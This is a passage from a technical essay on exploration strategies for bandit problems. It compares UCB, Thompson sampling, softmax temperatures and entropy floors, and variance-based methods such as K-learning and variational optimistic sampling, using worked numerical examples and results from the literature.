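Optimism and Thompson sampling look quite different, but Russo and Van Roy show that the same calculation bounds the regret of both. Let U be any upper bound on action values that the agent could work out from its data. The regret in one round is the sum of three differences:

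regret = [value of best − U(best)] + [U(best) − U(chosen)] + [U(chosen) − value of chosen]

The optimistic agent chooses the action with the highest U, so the middle difference is never positive. Under Thompson sampling, it averages zero. Given the data, U is a fixed number for each action, and the chosen action has the same probability distribution as the best action, so U(chosen) and U(best) have the same average.

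That leaves two terms. The first is positive only when the bound fails for the best action, which is rare if the bound is good. The second is roughly the width of the chosen action's interval, which shrinks like 1/√n after n tries. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, the widths for an action tried n times add up to something that grows at most like √n. The sum over all actions is largest when the agent divides T rounds evenly among K actions, which gives a bound on Bayes regret that grows like √(KT ln T).

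For an optimistic agent, U must be the bound the agent actually uses, so a poor bound weakens its guarantee. A Thompson sampling agent uses no bound, so the calculation holds for every U, including the best one. Russo and Van Roy think this is probably why Thompson sampling clearly beat several recent UCB algorithms in their simulations, where trying one action also gave information about others.

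In the wide case, the optimistic agent is certain to try B, so its expected regret in the first round is 0.315, compared with 0.184 for Thompson sampling. But it also learns about three times as much, and its information ratio is almost the same.

An agent can also combine a bonus with randomness. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh define a softmax over upper confidence bounds, which becomes ordinary UCB as the temperature falls to zero. If the bounds are 97.5 per cent quantiles and the temperature is 0.2, the agent picks B 98 per cent of the time in the wide case, and the policy entropy is 0.10. In the narrow case the two scores are nearly equal, so the agent picks B about half the time and the entropy is 0.69. In this example, the policy is much less random when the agent is more uncertain.

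### Many choices before any feedback

Choosing deterministically can be a disadvantage when an agent must make many choices before seeing any results. Suppose a website must make a thousand such choices. In the wide case, an optimistic agent that uses the 97.5 per cent quantile chooses B every time, for an expected loss of 200. Thompson sampling chooses B about 345 times, for an expected loss of 69. In the narrow case, the optimistic agent learns nothing about B, while Thompson sampling tries it about 23 times.

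Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, simulated the effect of delay with ten items to recommend, occasionally replacing an item with a new one. Each run lasted a million steps, and the table gives the average regret over 100 runs.

| Steps between feedback | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
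| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

They explain that Thompson sampling spreads its choices, while UCB repeats a poor choice until the next feedback arrives. But delay explains only part of the difference in the last row, because UCB was already far behind without it. Going from feedback at every step to feedback every thousand steps multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5.

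Theory points to repetition as the cause, and an agent can avoid repetition without randomising. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) considers rewards that arrive d rounds late. A UCB agent always takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound, so it may repeat a poor action for d rounds before finding out that it is poor. With K actions, this can add regret of order K × d. *Successive elimination* tries all remaining actions in turn and drops one when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. This adds regret of only about d. The order is fixed, so the policy entropy is zero.

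A UCB agent can also account for trials whose results have not arrived yet. With normal posteriors and known noise, the amount each trial reduces the variance does not depend on the reward, so the agent can calculate it in advance. If it lowers the bonus for B after each assignment in the website example, it gives B 93 of the thousand choices and A the rest, and the expected loss falls from 200 to 19.

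Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that unmodified Thompson sampling keeps its long-run performance when feedback comes in batches, as long as the batches grow more slowly than exponentially. With an adaptive schedule, a number of batches proportional to ln T is enough. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) proves that a version of UCB adapted to delays has the usual regret bound plus a penalty for the delay.

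### Equally good actions

If two actions are equally good, neither method loses reward whichever it chooses, but the two methods divide their trials very differently. An optimistic agent eventually splits its trials about evenly, because the action with fewer trials has the larger bonus and so catches up. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) proves a version of this result and describes the even split as desirable for fairness. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) reports the same result when two values are very close but not equal.

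Thompson sampling has no comparable correction. If one of the two actions starts badly, it gets fewer trials, so its estimate recovers slowly. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) ran 10,000 simulations with two identical arms, each for 10,000 rounds. The first arm's share of trials looked uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a 90/10 split was about as likely as a 50/50 one. *Thompson sampling* (2026), a paper on how often the method picks each arm, proves that an arm's number of trials settles to a predictable level only if the arm is worse than the best or is the only best arm.

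Anyone who analyses the data afterwards can rely on ordinary confidence intervals if the number of observations of each arm is nearly predictable. UCB achieves this even with ties.

### How large should the bonus be?

Unlike Thompson sampling, optimism requires someone to set how much the agent explores by choosing the size of the bonus. If the bonus is too small, the agent may abandon a good action for a very long time. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that when the bonus multiplier η is very small, worst-case regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−2η), which is close to linear. According to *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021), even a bonus tuned for the lowest average regret leaves a small chance of very large losses.

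If the bonus is too large, the agent wastes trials. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) tests UCB in three settings with four arms and 200 rounds. Raising the bonus multiplier from 2 to 3 increased regret by 20 to 31 per cent, and no single value was best in all three settings.

The bonus in UCB1 is large enough for rewards that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, which bases the bonus on an upper estimate of each action's reward variance, so actions with steadier rewards get a smaller bonus. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

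They also compared it with an epsilon-greedy agent whose ε fell in proportion to 1/t. When they tuned the rate of decrease for each problem, epsilon-greedy was nearly always best. Its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was off, and it did poorly when the worse actions had very different values, because it explored them all equally. UCB1-Tuned usually came close to well-tuned epsilon-greedy without any tuning. In these tests, the main practical advantage of the bonus was therefore that it did not need adjusting to the unknown gaps between action values.

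Chapelle and Li's advertising experiment is a harder test. It used real advertisements and page visits but simulated clicks, and the agent chose from an average of 1,364 advertisements. Regret in click rate was 5.00% for a purely greedy agent. For an optimistic agent, it was 4.99%, 4.22% and 4.14% with bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations. Standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81%, which fell to 3.72% when its posterior standard deviations were halved. Thompson sampling therefore also benefited slightly from tuning, but even the untuned version beat the optimistic agent at every bonus tested.

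In complicated problems, the bound may be hard to compute. Russo and Van Roy give the example of choosing the best point in a region with flat sides, where the reward is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates and the weights are unknown. Thompson sampling draws the weights and solves a linear program, for which fast methods exist. Maximising the usual upper confidence bound over the same region is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But they say that a simple, efficient UCB algorithm may be preferable where one exists, and that Thompson sampling requires a full probabilistic model, which can be hard to specify.

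### Replacing part of the reward with uncertainty

A bonus is added to an estimated reward that may itself be unreliable. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, avoid this by giving the estimate less weight while the agent is unsure. Their method is for problems where choices have later consequences. The agent plans with the score

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is, for example, a posterior standard deviation, and P is its current size divided by its maximum. At first the agent mostly seeks information, and as P falls it relies increasingly on its reward estimates. It computes the best plan for these scores and follows it, with no deliberate randomness.

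Ma and Lee prove that, with S situations, A actions and a discount factor γ, regret over T rounds grows like √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate when T is large enough. The result also holds for a class of priors that includes common choices.

They tested the method on two standard problems, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table compares average total rewards.

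| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Lee's method | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bayesian bonus (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Same kind of model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

These results support exploring according to uncertainty much more strongly than they support the new formula. On Chain, a bonus based on posterior variance scored 3,465, which differs from the new method's score by only 8, well within the sampling error. The formula showed a clearer advantage on larger problems. In one, the agent had to cross a grid to find a reward in the far corner, and Thompson sampling fell behind as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suggest that Thompson sampling drew new hypotheses too often, so the agent explored unnecessarily even when it had almost solved the task.

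## Let posterior variance set the floor on randomness

An agent could keep soft actor-critic's entropy floor but raise it when the agent's posteriors are wide and lower it as they narrow. With two arms, a well-chosen floor reproduces Thompson sampling exactly, but with three it can waste half of the agent's exploratory trials, because a single number for the whole policy does not identify which arm the agent is unsure about.

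### From a floor to a temperature

Write m_i for the posterior mean of action i and p_i for the probability of choosing it. With an entropy floor h, the agent's problem in each round is to

maximise the sum of p_i × m_i, subject to policy entropy ≥ h

To solve it, put a price τ on entropy and a price ν on the condition that the probabilities add up to one. At the best policy, a small change in any p_i brings no further gain, so for every action

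m_i − τ × (ln p_i + 1) − ν = 0

This makes ln p_i equal to m_i/τ plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Therefore

p_i = exp(m_i/τ) / (sum over all actions j of exp(m_j/τ))

which is the softmax policy, with the constraint's multiplier τ as its temperature. If one action has the highest estimate, the entropy of this policy rises steadily from zero to ln K as the temperature rises from zero to infinity. Each floor in between therefore corresponds to exactly one temperature.

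Posterior variance can set either the entropy floor h or the temperature τ. Suppose the floor for arms A and B is 0.644 when the posterior standard deviation s is 0.5, so that B gets 34 per cent of the choices. If the floor is proportional to the variance, it falls to 0.026 when s is 0.1, and B gets 0.4 per cent. If it is proportional to the standard deviation, it falls only to 0.129, and B gets 2.8 per cent.

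Both versions have a serious fault, because the floor ignores the posterior means. If B's posterior mean were −10 instead of 0.8, with s still at 0.5, the agent would have no reason to try B. A floor of 0.644 would still force it to take B 34 per cent of the time, at an expected loss of 3.8 per round. If the agent set the temperature equal to s instead, it would take B less than once in a billion rounds. It is therefore much safer to use the variance alone to set the temperature than to set a floor, which also has to take account of the gap between the means.

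### With two arms, the floor can reproduce Thompson sampling

One possible floor is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which arm is best. This entropy is high only when the arms' posteriors overlap, so it would be almost zero for an arm with an estimate of −10.

With two arms, only two policies have any given entropy below ln 2. One gives the arms probabilities p and 1 − p, and the other swaps them. The agent maximises expected reward, so it picks the one that favours the higher estimate. Thompson sampling's policy has the same entropy by construction, and with normal posteriors it also favours the higher estimate. The agent's policy is therefore the same as Thompson sampling's, with a 66/34 split in the wide case and 97.7/2.3 in the narrow one.

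This depends on the shape of the posteriors. Suppose arm B is worth 1.1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its posterior mean is 0.66, but it has a 60 per cent chance of being better than arm A, so Thompson sampling chooses it 60 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises expected reward under the entropy floor chooses B only 40 per cent of the time, because that split has the same entropy as Thompson sampling's and a higher expected reward.

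The equivalence also has little practical use. To set the floor, the agent already needs the probability that each arm is best, and it could just choose each arm with that probability.

### With three arms, the floor wastes trials

Another arm, C, has the same posterior mean as B, 0.8, but a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.5. Arm A is still worth exactly 1.0, so C would have to be 20 standard deviations better than expected to match it, and trying C is pointless. Thompson sampling takes B 34 per cent of the time and practically never takes C.

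The entropy of the agent's beliefs about the best arm is still 0.644, since C is almost certainly not the best. But softmax gives B and C equal probability because their estimates are the same. At an entropy of 0.644, it chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, so half of the trials away from A are wasted on C. Softmax loses less expected reward per round than Thompson sampling (0.040 against 0.069), but more for each trial of B (0.4 against 0.2).

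Adding useless arms makes this worse. With ten arms like C, the same floor gives B about 1 per cent of the choices. Raising the floor would increase B's share, but each of the ten arms like C would get just as much.

One simple fix is to use uncertainty to choose among randomly sampled actions. In *Bounded Exploration with World Model Uncertainty in Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Qiao, Williams and colleagues (2024) use soft actor-critic to propose a batch of actions, for example 100. Five neural networks then predict what each action would lead to, and the agent favours actions on which the predictions disagree most. This method had the highest average score in six of eight comparisons on simulated movement tasks. The average reward rose from 68 to 140 on one task but fell from 776 to 475 on another. Several of the gains were small relative to the scatter between runs,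 and there were as few as three runs per task. The disagreement between networks measures uncertainty about the next state, which may have little to do with uncertainty about an action's value.

### Scale the noise separately for each arm

An equivalent form of softmax suggests a more direct repair. The agent can add random noise to each arm's estimated value and choose the arm with the highest total, instead of calculating probabilities. If the noise is the temperature multiplied by a draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the agent chooses each arm with exactly its softmax probability. In this form, ordinary softmax is flawed because it adds noise of the same size to every arm.

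Under Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, the remedy that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose, the agent picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + (C/√n) × Gumbel draw

where n is the number of trials of that arm and C is a constant, ideally the standard deviation σ of the reward noise. The multiplier is then the standard error of the average, which is close to the posterior standard deviation once the prior has little effect. If the agent uses the posterior standard deviations of the three arms as multipliers, it takes B 49 per cent of the time and C about once in a billion rounds.

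Thompson sampling with normal posteriors does the same with normal noise, but the difference in the tails affects regret. A Gumbel draw exceeds a large x with probability roughly exp(−x). Noise on a worse arm therefore exceeds a gap Δ with probability about exp(−Δ√n/C), which falls to 1/T only after C² × (ln T)²/Δ² trials. With normal noise, about 2C² × ln T/Δ² trials are enough.

This explains the form of the guarantee. With C equal to σ, regret is at most of the order of

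sum over worse arms of σ² × (ln(TΔ²/σ²))²/Δ

so it grows with the square of the logarithm instead of the logarithm itself. Unlike the softmax schedule with logarithmic regret, the rule needs neither the gap nor the number of rounds in advance. A second bound, 200σ × √(KT) × ln K, holds for any gaps. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also construct problems in which regret reaches ½√(KT) × ln K when C is 1, so the factor ln K is unavoidable. The constant of 200 is very loose. For ten arms with success-or-failure rewards and a million rounds, the bound allows a regret of about 730,000.

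The method still has a guarantee if C is too small, but the bound contains the factor exp(σ²/2C²). That factor is 1.6 when C equals σ and about 3,000 when C is a quarter of σ.

In their experiment, the best of ten arms succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, over a million rounds. Some versions of softmax did reasonably well with a lucky choice of temperature. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the best arm's first 5,000 rewards set to zero. All the standard versions of softmax failed to find the best arm, while Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and a UCB rule still performed well.

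A related method removes the extra logarithm. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revive a rule from a 2013 PhD thesis that chooses each arm with probability proportional to

exp(−n × (estimated gap)²/(2σ²))

where the estimated gap is the difference between the arm's average and the highest average. They could not verify the original proof and supply a new one. It shows that regret reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for normal rewards, and that in the worst case it grows no faster than √(KT ln T). With 1/s² in place of n/σ², the rule takes B 48 per cent of the time in the three-arm example and effectively never takes C.

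The rule is a softmax in which each arm has its own temperature, 2s²/gap. Unlike Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, it gives a formula for the choice probabilities, which helps when later reweighting the data by the probability of each choice.

### Derive the temperature from the optimal plan

Cohen and Treetanthiploet derive a variance-based temperature differently. Their objective is to maximize expected discounted reward, as in the Gittins problem, but trying one arm may also reveal something about others, so the Gittins index no longer solves the problem. They look for an approximate solution when posterior variances are small.

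The obvious method is to work out how much the next observation can change the value of the agent's best option, using a Taylor expansion. This fails because the value of the best option has a kink where two arms tie. They therefore add a small reward for entropy, λ × policy entropy, to each round. The highest of the estimates then becomes a smooth function of them,

λ × ln(sum over arms of exp(m_i/λ))

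and the kink turns into a rounded corner about λ wide.

The expansion now works. A trial of an arm moves its estimate up or down at random, and the average gain from a random move along a curve is half the curvature multiplied by the variance of the move. For independent arms with normal rewards, this gives

learning premium = p_i(1 − p_i)/(2λ) × (expected fall in the arm's variance from one trial)

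where p_i is the arm's softmax probability at temperature λ. The agent adds to each estimate the premium multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and then chooses by softmax with temperature λ. They call the method Asymptotic Randomised Control.

The premium is a smoothed value of information. With arms A and B in the wide case and λ at 0.25, it is 0.021 per later round, close to the exact gain of 0.023 from a single trial. When trying one arm reveals something about others, the premium adds up the benefits for all of them. In one simulation, one arm's reward was 1 lower than it would otherwise have been, but trying it revealed the rewards of all 50 arms. The new method did much better than most of the methods it was compared with. Thompson sampling and optimistic rules do not favor an arm for revealing the rewards of others.

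We still need to decide how large λ should be. Here d is the size of the posterior covariance, which for independent arms can be the largest posterior variance. The entropy reward makes the agent choose too randomly, which adds an error proportional to λ. The Taylor expansion has errors of order d³/λ² and d⁴/λ³, which grow as λ shrinks and the corner gets sharper. If λ is proportional to d^κ, the three errors are proportional to d^κ, d^(3−2κ) and d^(4−3κ). When d is small, the error with the lowest exponent is the largest.

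| Temperature proportional to | Exponent, excess randomness | Exponents, Taylor expansion | Lowest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.5 (the standard deviation) | 0.5 | 2 and 2.5 | 0.5 |
| d (the variance) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| d^1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |

At κ = 1, all three exponents are 1, and the bound on lost reward is proportional to the variance. Any other κ lowers at least one exponent. At κ = 1/2, the bound is proportional to the standard deviation, as it is for a purely greedy agent. These are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that a temperature proportional to the standard deviation always earns less than one proportional to the variance.

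The exponent has an intuitive explanation. When the posterior is narrow, one trial moves an arm's estimate by about s²/σ. The agent can value such a move only if the corner is rounded over at least that width, but rounding it further makes the agent choose too randomly.

They also prove that the agent eventually learns every arm's value, provided that expected rewards are bounded and that trying every arm infinitely often would reveal all the values. If d never fell below some positive number, the temperature would also stay above a positive level, and each arm would keep at least some fixed positive chance of selection in every round. The agent would then try every arm infinitely often and learn all the values, so d would shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption. An agent that follows the Gittins index is not guaranteed to learn every arm's value.

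The shared temperature still causes trouble in the three-arm example. With λ equal to the largest variance, 0.25, and a discount factor of 0.9, the premium lifts B's score from 0.80 to 0.96 and leaves C's at 0.80, so the agent takes B 37 per cent of the time. But it still takes C 19 per cent of the time, because B's variance sets the temperature for every arm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the premium counts eleven times as much and the agent takes B 99.7 per cent of the time. Its policy entropy falls to about 0.02, although its temperature has not changed.

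Cohen and Treetanthiploet found a similar problem in simulations with 50 arms and 2,000 rounds. The agent soon stopped trying the clearly worse arms, so their variances stayed large and kept the temperature high. It identified the best few arms but kept choosing randomly among them, and regret rose slowly and steadily. When they made the agent always choose the arm with the highest score, the regret curve flattened.

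### Choose the temperature that minimises a bound on regret

*K-learning* chooses the temperature to limit Bayes regret. O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, starts from an agent that likes uncertainty about values to a controlled degree. Its utility for a value x is τ × (exp(x/τ) − 1), which curves upwards, so a doubtful value is worth more to it than a certain one with the same mean. With a normal posterior, the agent is indifferent between arm i and a sure reward of

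K_i = m_i + s_i²/(2τ)

and it chooses by softmax over these K-values at the same temperature τ. The temperature therefore does two jobs. Lowering it makes the choice less random but increases the bonus for uncertainty.

The regret bound starts from an inequality for the largest action value. For any positive τ,

E[largest action value] ≤ τ × ln(sum over arms of exp(K_i/τ))

The right side equals the average K-value under the softmax policy plus τ times the policy's entropy. Subtracting the reward that the agent expects from its choice leaves

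expected regret in the round ≤ (average of s² over the policy)/(2τ) + τ × policy entropy

A low temperature makes the first term large, and a high one makes the second term large. The best compromise satisfies

τ = √(average of s² over the policy / (2 × policy entropy))

The policy depends on τ, so the agent finds τ numerically, which is easy because the problem is convex. For arms A and B, the optimal temperature is 0.34 in the wide case, where the agent takes B 62 per cent of the time, and 0.041 in the narrow case, where it takes B 13 per cent of the time.

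Alternatively, the agent can follow a fixed schedule in which the temperature in round t is roughly proportional to √(K ln t/(t ln K)). The schedule does not depend on the posteriors, but the bonus still does. Either way, Bayes regret in a bandit problem grows no faster than √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. O'Donoghue also proves a bound for problems where choices have later consequences, which exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of √L, where L is the number of steps in an attempt, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

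*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares K-learning with soft Q-learning, which belongs to the same family as soft actor-critic. Both methods use softmax policies and smoothed values. K-learning adds a temperature schedule and a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried each action, and the paper credits these two small changes with making K-learning a principled way to explore.

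In the three-arm example, K-learning chooses A 26 per cent of the time, B 61 per cent and C 13 per cent. The bonus sends most trials to B, but the single temperature still gives C an unjustified share.

### Give each arm its own temperature

*Variational Bayesian optimistic sampling*, the method that O'Donoghue and Lattimore used against Thompson sampling in games, removes this last restriction. It rests on a limit to how good an arm can be on average in the cases where it is the best one. If arm i has a normal posterior and a probability p_i of being best, then for any positive τ_i

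E[value of arm i, if it is the best] ≤ m_i + s_i²/(2τ_i) − τ_i × ln p_i

The value of τ_i that makes this bound tightest is s_i/√(−2 ln p_i), and each arm can have its own. The bound then becomes m_i + s_i × √(−2 ln p_i). Its average over the arms, weighted by the chance that each is best, can't be less than the expected value of the best arm. The method treats the probabilities as unknown and picks the policy that maximises

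sum over arms of p_i × (m_i + s_i × √(−2 ln p_i))

The first part of each term is the expected reward. The second works like an optimistic bonus, except that it is larger for arms the agent rarely chooses.

When A's value is known and A keeps a share of the choices, the probability p of choosing any other arm satisfies a simple condition at the maximum. If y = √(−2 ln p), then y − 1/y equals that arm's shortfall divided by its posterior standard deviation. For B this ratio is 0.4, which gives y = 1.22 and a probability of 48 per cent. In the narrow case the ratio is 2, and B's probability is 5.4 per cent. For C the ratio is 20, and the probability is around 10⁻⁸⁷. This method therefore passes the three-arm test, which the single-temperature methods fail.

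| Method | Arm A | Arm B (s = 0.5) | Arm C (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Entropy floor of 0.644 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Maillard sampling | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Asymptotic Randomised Control, discount factor 0.9 | 43% | 37% | 19% |
| K-learning | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| Variational Bayesian optimistic sampling | 52% | 48% | 0% |

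O'Donoghue and Lattimore prove a regret bound for a whole set of policies, which they call the *optimistic set*. A policy belongs to it if the sum that their method maximises is at least as large as the expected value of the best arm. Thompson sampling always qualifies in a bandit problem. If the agent stays in the set in every round, and the noise and the prior are no wider than a standard normal distribution, its Bayes regret is at most

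√(2KT × ln K × (1 + ln T))

The proof first bounds the regret in each round by the sum of p_i × s_i × √(−2 ln p_i). Summed over all rounds, this is at most the square root of the product of two totals. One is the total policy entropy, which is at most T × ln K. The other measures how quickly trials narrow the posteriors, and it is at most 2K × (1 + ln T). Higher policy entropy therefore raises the bound, and the policy must be optimistic enough to justify the increase.

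With two arms, the optimistic set implies an entropy floor. In the wide case, the set contains policies that take B between about 15 and 79 per cent of the time, so their entropy is at least 0.42. In the narrow case, the range is about 0.75 to 11.7 per cent and the lowest entropy is 0.04. The floor falls as the posterior narrows, as a variance-based floor should, and here it follows from a regret bound. The narrow case also has an entropy ceiling of 0.36.

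Membership of the set is sufficient for low regret, but not necessary. An optimistic agent that takes B with certainty in the wide case is outside the set, and so is K-learning with its 13 per cent in the narrow case. Both have their own regret guarantees.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, extend the method to choices with later consequences. They describe the calculation as a game between two players. One chooses how often to visit each situation and take each action there, and gains from high estimates, uncertainty and entropy. The other sets a separate temperature for each situation-action pair to minimize the total. Where the agent is certain, the temperature can fall to zero, which removes the reward for randomness.

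Their example resembles the earlier chain of positions, except that the agent must reach the end to learn whether the last position is worth 1 or −1. Soft Q-learning continues with probability one half at each position, so the number of attempts it needs grows like 2ᴸ for a chain of L positions. Thompson sampling needs two attempts on average, and the new method reaches the end on its first attempt.

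### Standard deviation or variance?

The derivations disagree about how fast the temperature should fall. For K arms with equal means and equal posterior standard deviations s, the policy entropy is ln K, and K-learning's formula reduces to

τ = s/√(2 ln K)

This is 0.85s for two arms and 0.33s for a hundred. Equal arms get equal shares at any temperature, so here τ affects only the bonus and how the policy would respond if the estimates moved apart. Asymptotic Randomised Control makes the temperature proportional to s². The table shows the effect on arm B when A is the only other arm and the agent uses the estimates without any bonus or premium.

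| Temperature | Chance of B, s = 0.5 | Chance of B, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 40% | 12% |
| s² | 31% | 2 in a billion |

The rules give nearly the same result in the wide case but differ by a factor of almost 60 million in the narrow one. With a chance of two in a billion, the agent would wait about 490 million rounds on average before trying B again, compared with 44 under Thompson sampling. The theorem that the agent eventually learns everything is consistent with the longer wait.

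Part of the difference comes from units. A temperature has the same units as the reward, and so does s, but s² does not. If rewards were in pence instead of pounds, s² would be 10,000 times as large but the gap only 100 times as large, so using s² as the temperature would give a different policy. The rule therefore needs a constant with units of 1/reward, which Cohen and Treetanthiploet leave to the user. A natural choice would be 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. The temperature is then s²/σ, which is roughly how far one more reward would move the estimate, whereas s measures how far the estimate may be from the truth.

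The two derivations also optimise different things. K-learning minimises an upper bound on the expected regret in the current round, for an agent that will not be told the later value of its information. It sets the temperature and the bonus together, so neither makes sense without the other. Cohen and Treetanthiploet minimise an upper bound on the discounted reward the agent loses relative to the best possible plan. Their learning premium already encourages useful trials, and they add randomness mainly to make the calculation possible, so they want as little of it as the approximation allows.

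The premium can also scale with either the standard deviation or the variance. Cohen and Treetanthiploet note that approximations to the Gittins index for normal rewards give a premium proportional to the standard deviation. Their own premium for two nearly equal arms is proportional to the variance when the posterior is narrow. Russo's version of the Gittins result holds as the discount factor approaches 1 with the posterior fixed, whereas Cohen and Treetanthiploet's result holds as the posterior narrows with the discount factor fixed.

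If we judge an agent by long-run regret on a fixed problem, neither power of s is right by itself. Suppose B's true value is 0.8, its estimate stays at 0.8, and the noise variance is 1, so s² is about 1/n after n trials. A rough calculation gives these numbers of trials of B in a million rounds.

| Temperature | Chance of B after n trials, roughly | Trials of B in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
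| s | exp(−0.2√n) | 1,600 |
| s² | exp(−0.2n) | 60 |
| 2s²/gap (Maillard sampling) | exp(−0.02n) | 500 |

The Lai–Robbins limit grows like 2 ln T/Δ², or about 690 trials here before smaller corrections. With temperature s, the number of trials grows like (ln T)²/Δ², which is more than necessary. With temperature s², it grows like ln T/Δ, which is too slow when the gap is small. With this temperature, the agent loses very little if B is the worse arm, but its regret must grow faster than a reliable agent's on some other problem where a good arm had a bad start. Only the third temperature, which depends on the estimated gap as well as the variance, gives the right rate.

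## Whether variance measures the worth of an experiment

Posterior variance measures how little the agent knows about an arm. The worth of a trial also depends on how much the agent would learn from it, whether the agent would have learned the same thing anyway, and how much that knowledge would affect its reward. In each of the next four cases, variance is a poor measure of at least one of these.

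### Results the agent would see anyway

Suppose the agent sees the reward arm B would have given in every round, even when it chooses A. Cohen and Treetanthiploet use a case like this to object to treating uncertainty as attractive in itself. B's posterior narrows at the same rate whichever arm the agent chooses, so the agent should choose the arm with the higher estimate. With B's estimate at 0.8, that arm is A, however large s is.

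Thompson sampling still takes B 34 per cent of the time in the wide case, and an optimistic agent that uses the 97.5 per cent quantile takes it every time. Averaged over the prior, Thompson sampling loses roughly 2 more than a greedy agent over a thousand rounds, and the optimistic agent loses roughly 8 more. These extra losses bring no benefit, though they are small because the results the agent sees without exploring soon show which arm is better. Russo and colleagues call Thompson sampling a poor fit for problems that need little active exploration, where greedier methods usually do better.

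### An arm worth trying because of the others

Cohen and Treetanthiploet also describe a bandit with 100 arms in which the first always gives a reward of 0, but playing it once reveals the values of the other 99. Suppose those values have independent normal posteriors with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5. The best of the 99 then has an expected value of about 2.25. Compared with picking one of them blindly and staying with it, playing the first arm once loses 1.0 in that round and gains about 1.25 in each later round, so the gain exceeds the loss after one more round. With a standard deviation of 0.1, recovering the loss takes about four rounds.

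This arm's reward is already known, so its posterior variance is zero. Thompson sampling never picks it because it is never the best arm, and an optimistic agent never picks it because the arm's score is 0. Both would need at least 99 rounds to try each of the other arms once.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a version that is closer to real problems. In everyday terms, exactly one of 1,024 ingredients works, and the agent may test any equal mixture. A mixture of k ingredients gives a reward of 1/k if it contains the right one and nothing otherwise. Only a pure ingredient can be the best action, so Thompson sampling tests them one at a time and fails about 511 times on average. A mixture of half the ingredients has the same expected reward as a pure one, 1/1,024, but its result rules out half the candidates, so repeated halving finds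 the right ingredient in ten tests. If a safe option also offers a reward of 0.5, the knowledge gradient, like Thompson sampling, tests ingredients one at a time in a long problem, because only a pure ingredient could reveal the answer in one step.

### Equal doubt, unequal noise

If every action in a bandit problem is given a copy with the same average reward but much noisier results, there is never a reason to prefer the noisy copy. Yet Kirschner and Krause (2018) point out in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* that neither UCB nor Thompson sampling favors one version over the other, because both choose actions based only on which average rewards are plausible.

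The same problem is easier to measure with separate arms. Let arm D have the same posterior as arm B in the wide case, but reward noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. One trial of B cuts its variance from 0.25 to 0.20, while one trial of D cuts it from 0.25 to 0.2494. Matching the information from one trial of B takes 100 trials of D, which sacrifice 20 in expected reward instead of 0.2. The expected gain from a single trial of B makes up for its loss over about nine later rounds, whereas any batch of trials of D fixed in advance needs at least about 880.

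Thompson sampling starts by giving B and D 28 per cent of the choices each. After 100 trials of each, with both estimates still at 0.8, it gives D about 32 per cent and B about 1 per cent. D gets more trials because the noise has kept its posterior wide.

In a very long problem, some of this persistence is necessary, because the Lai–Robbins limit is proportional to the noise variance. If D is worth 0.8, a reliable agent needs about 69,000 trials of it in a million rounds, compared with 690 for B. An agent with only a few hundred rounds should not explore D.

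### High entropy with little at stake

If B's estimate is 1.0, the same as A's value, and its posterior standard deviation is 0.01, the agent is as uncertain as it can be about which arm is best. The entropy is 0.693, slightly above the 0.644 of the wide case, but perfect information would be worth only 0.004 per round, compared with 0.115 in the wide case. Even after 10,000 trials of B, the entropy would still average 0.5.

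This does little harm with two arms, since the agent loses almost nothing whichever it picks, but with many arms the agent can lose a lot of reward, as in the earlier example of a gambler with a thousand arms and only ten plays.

### Regret squared, divided by information

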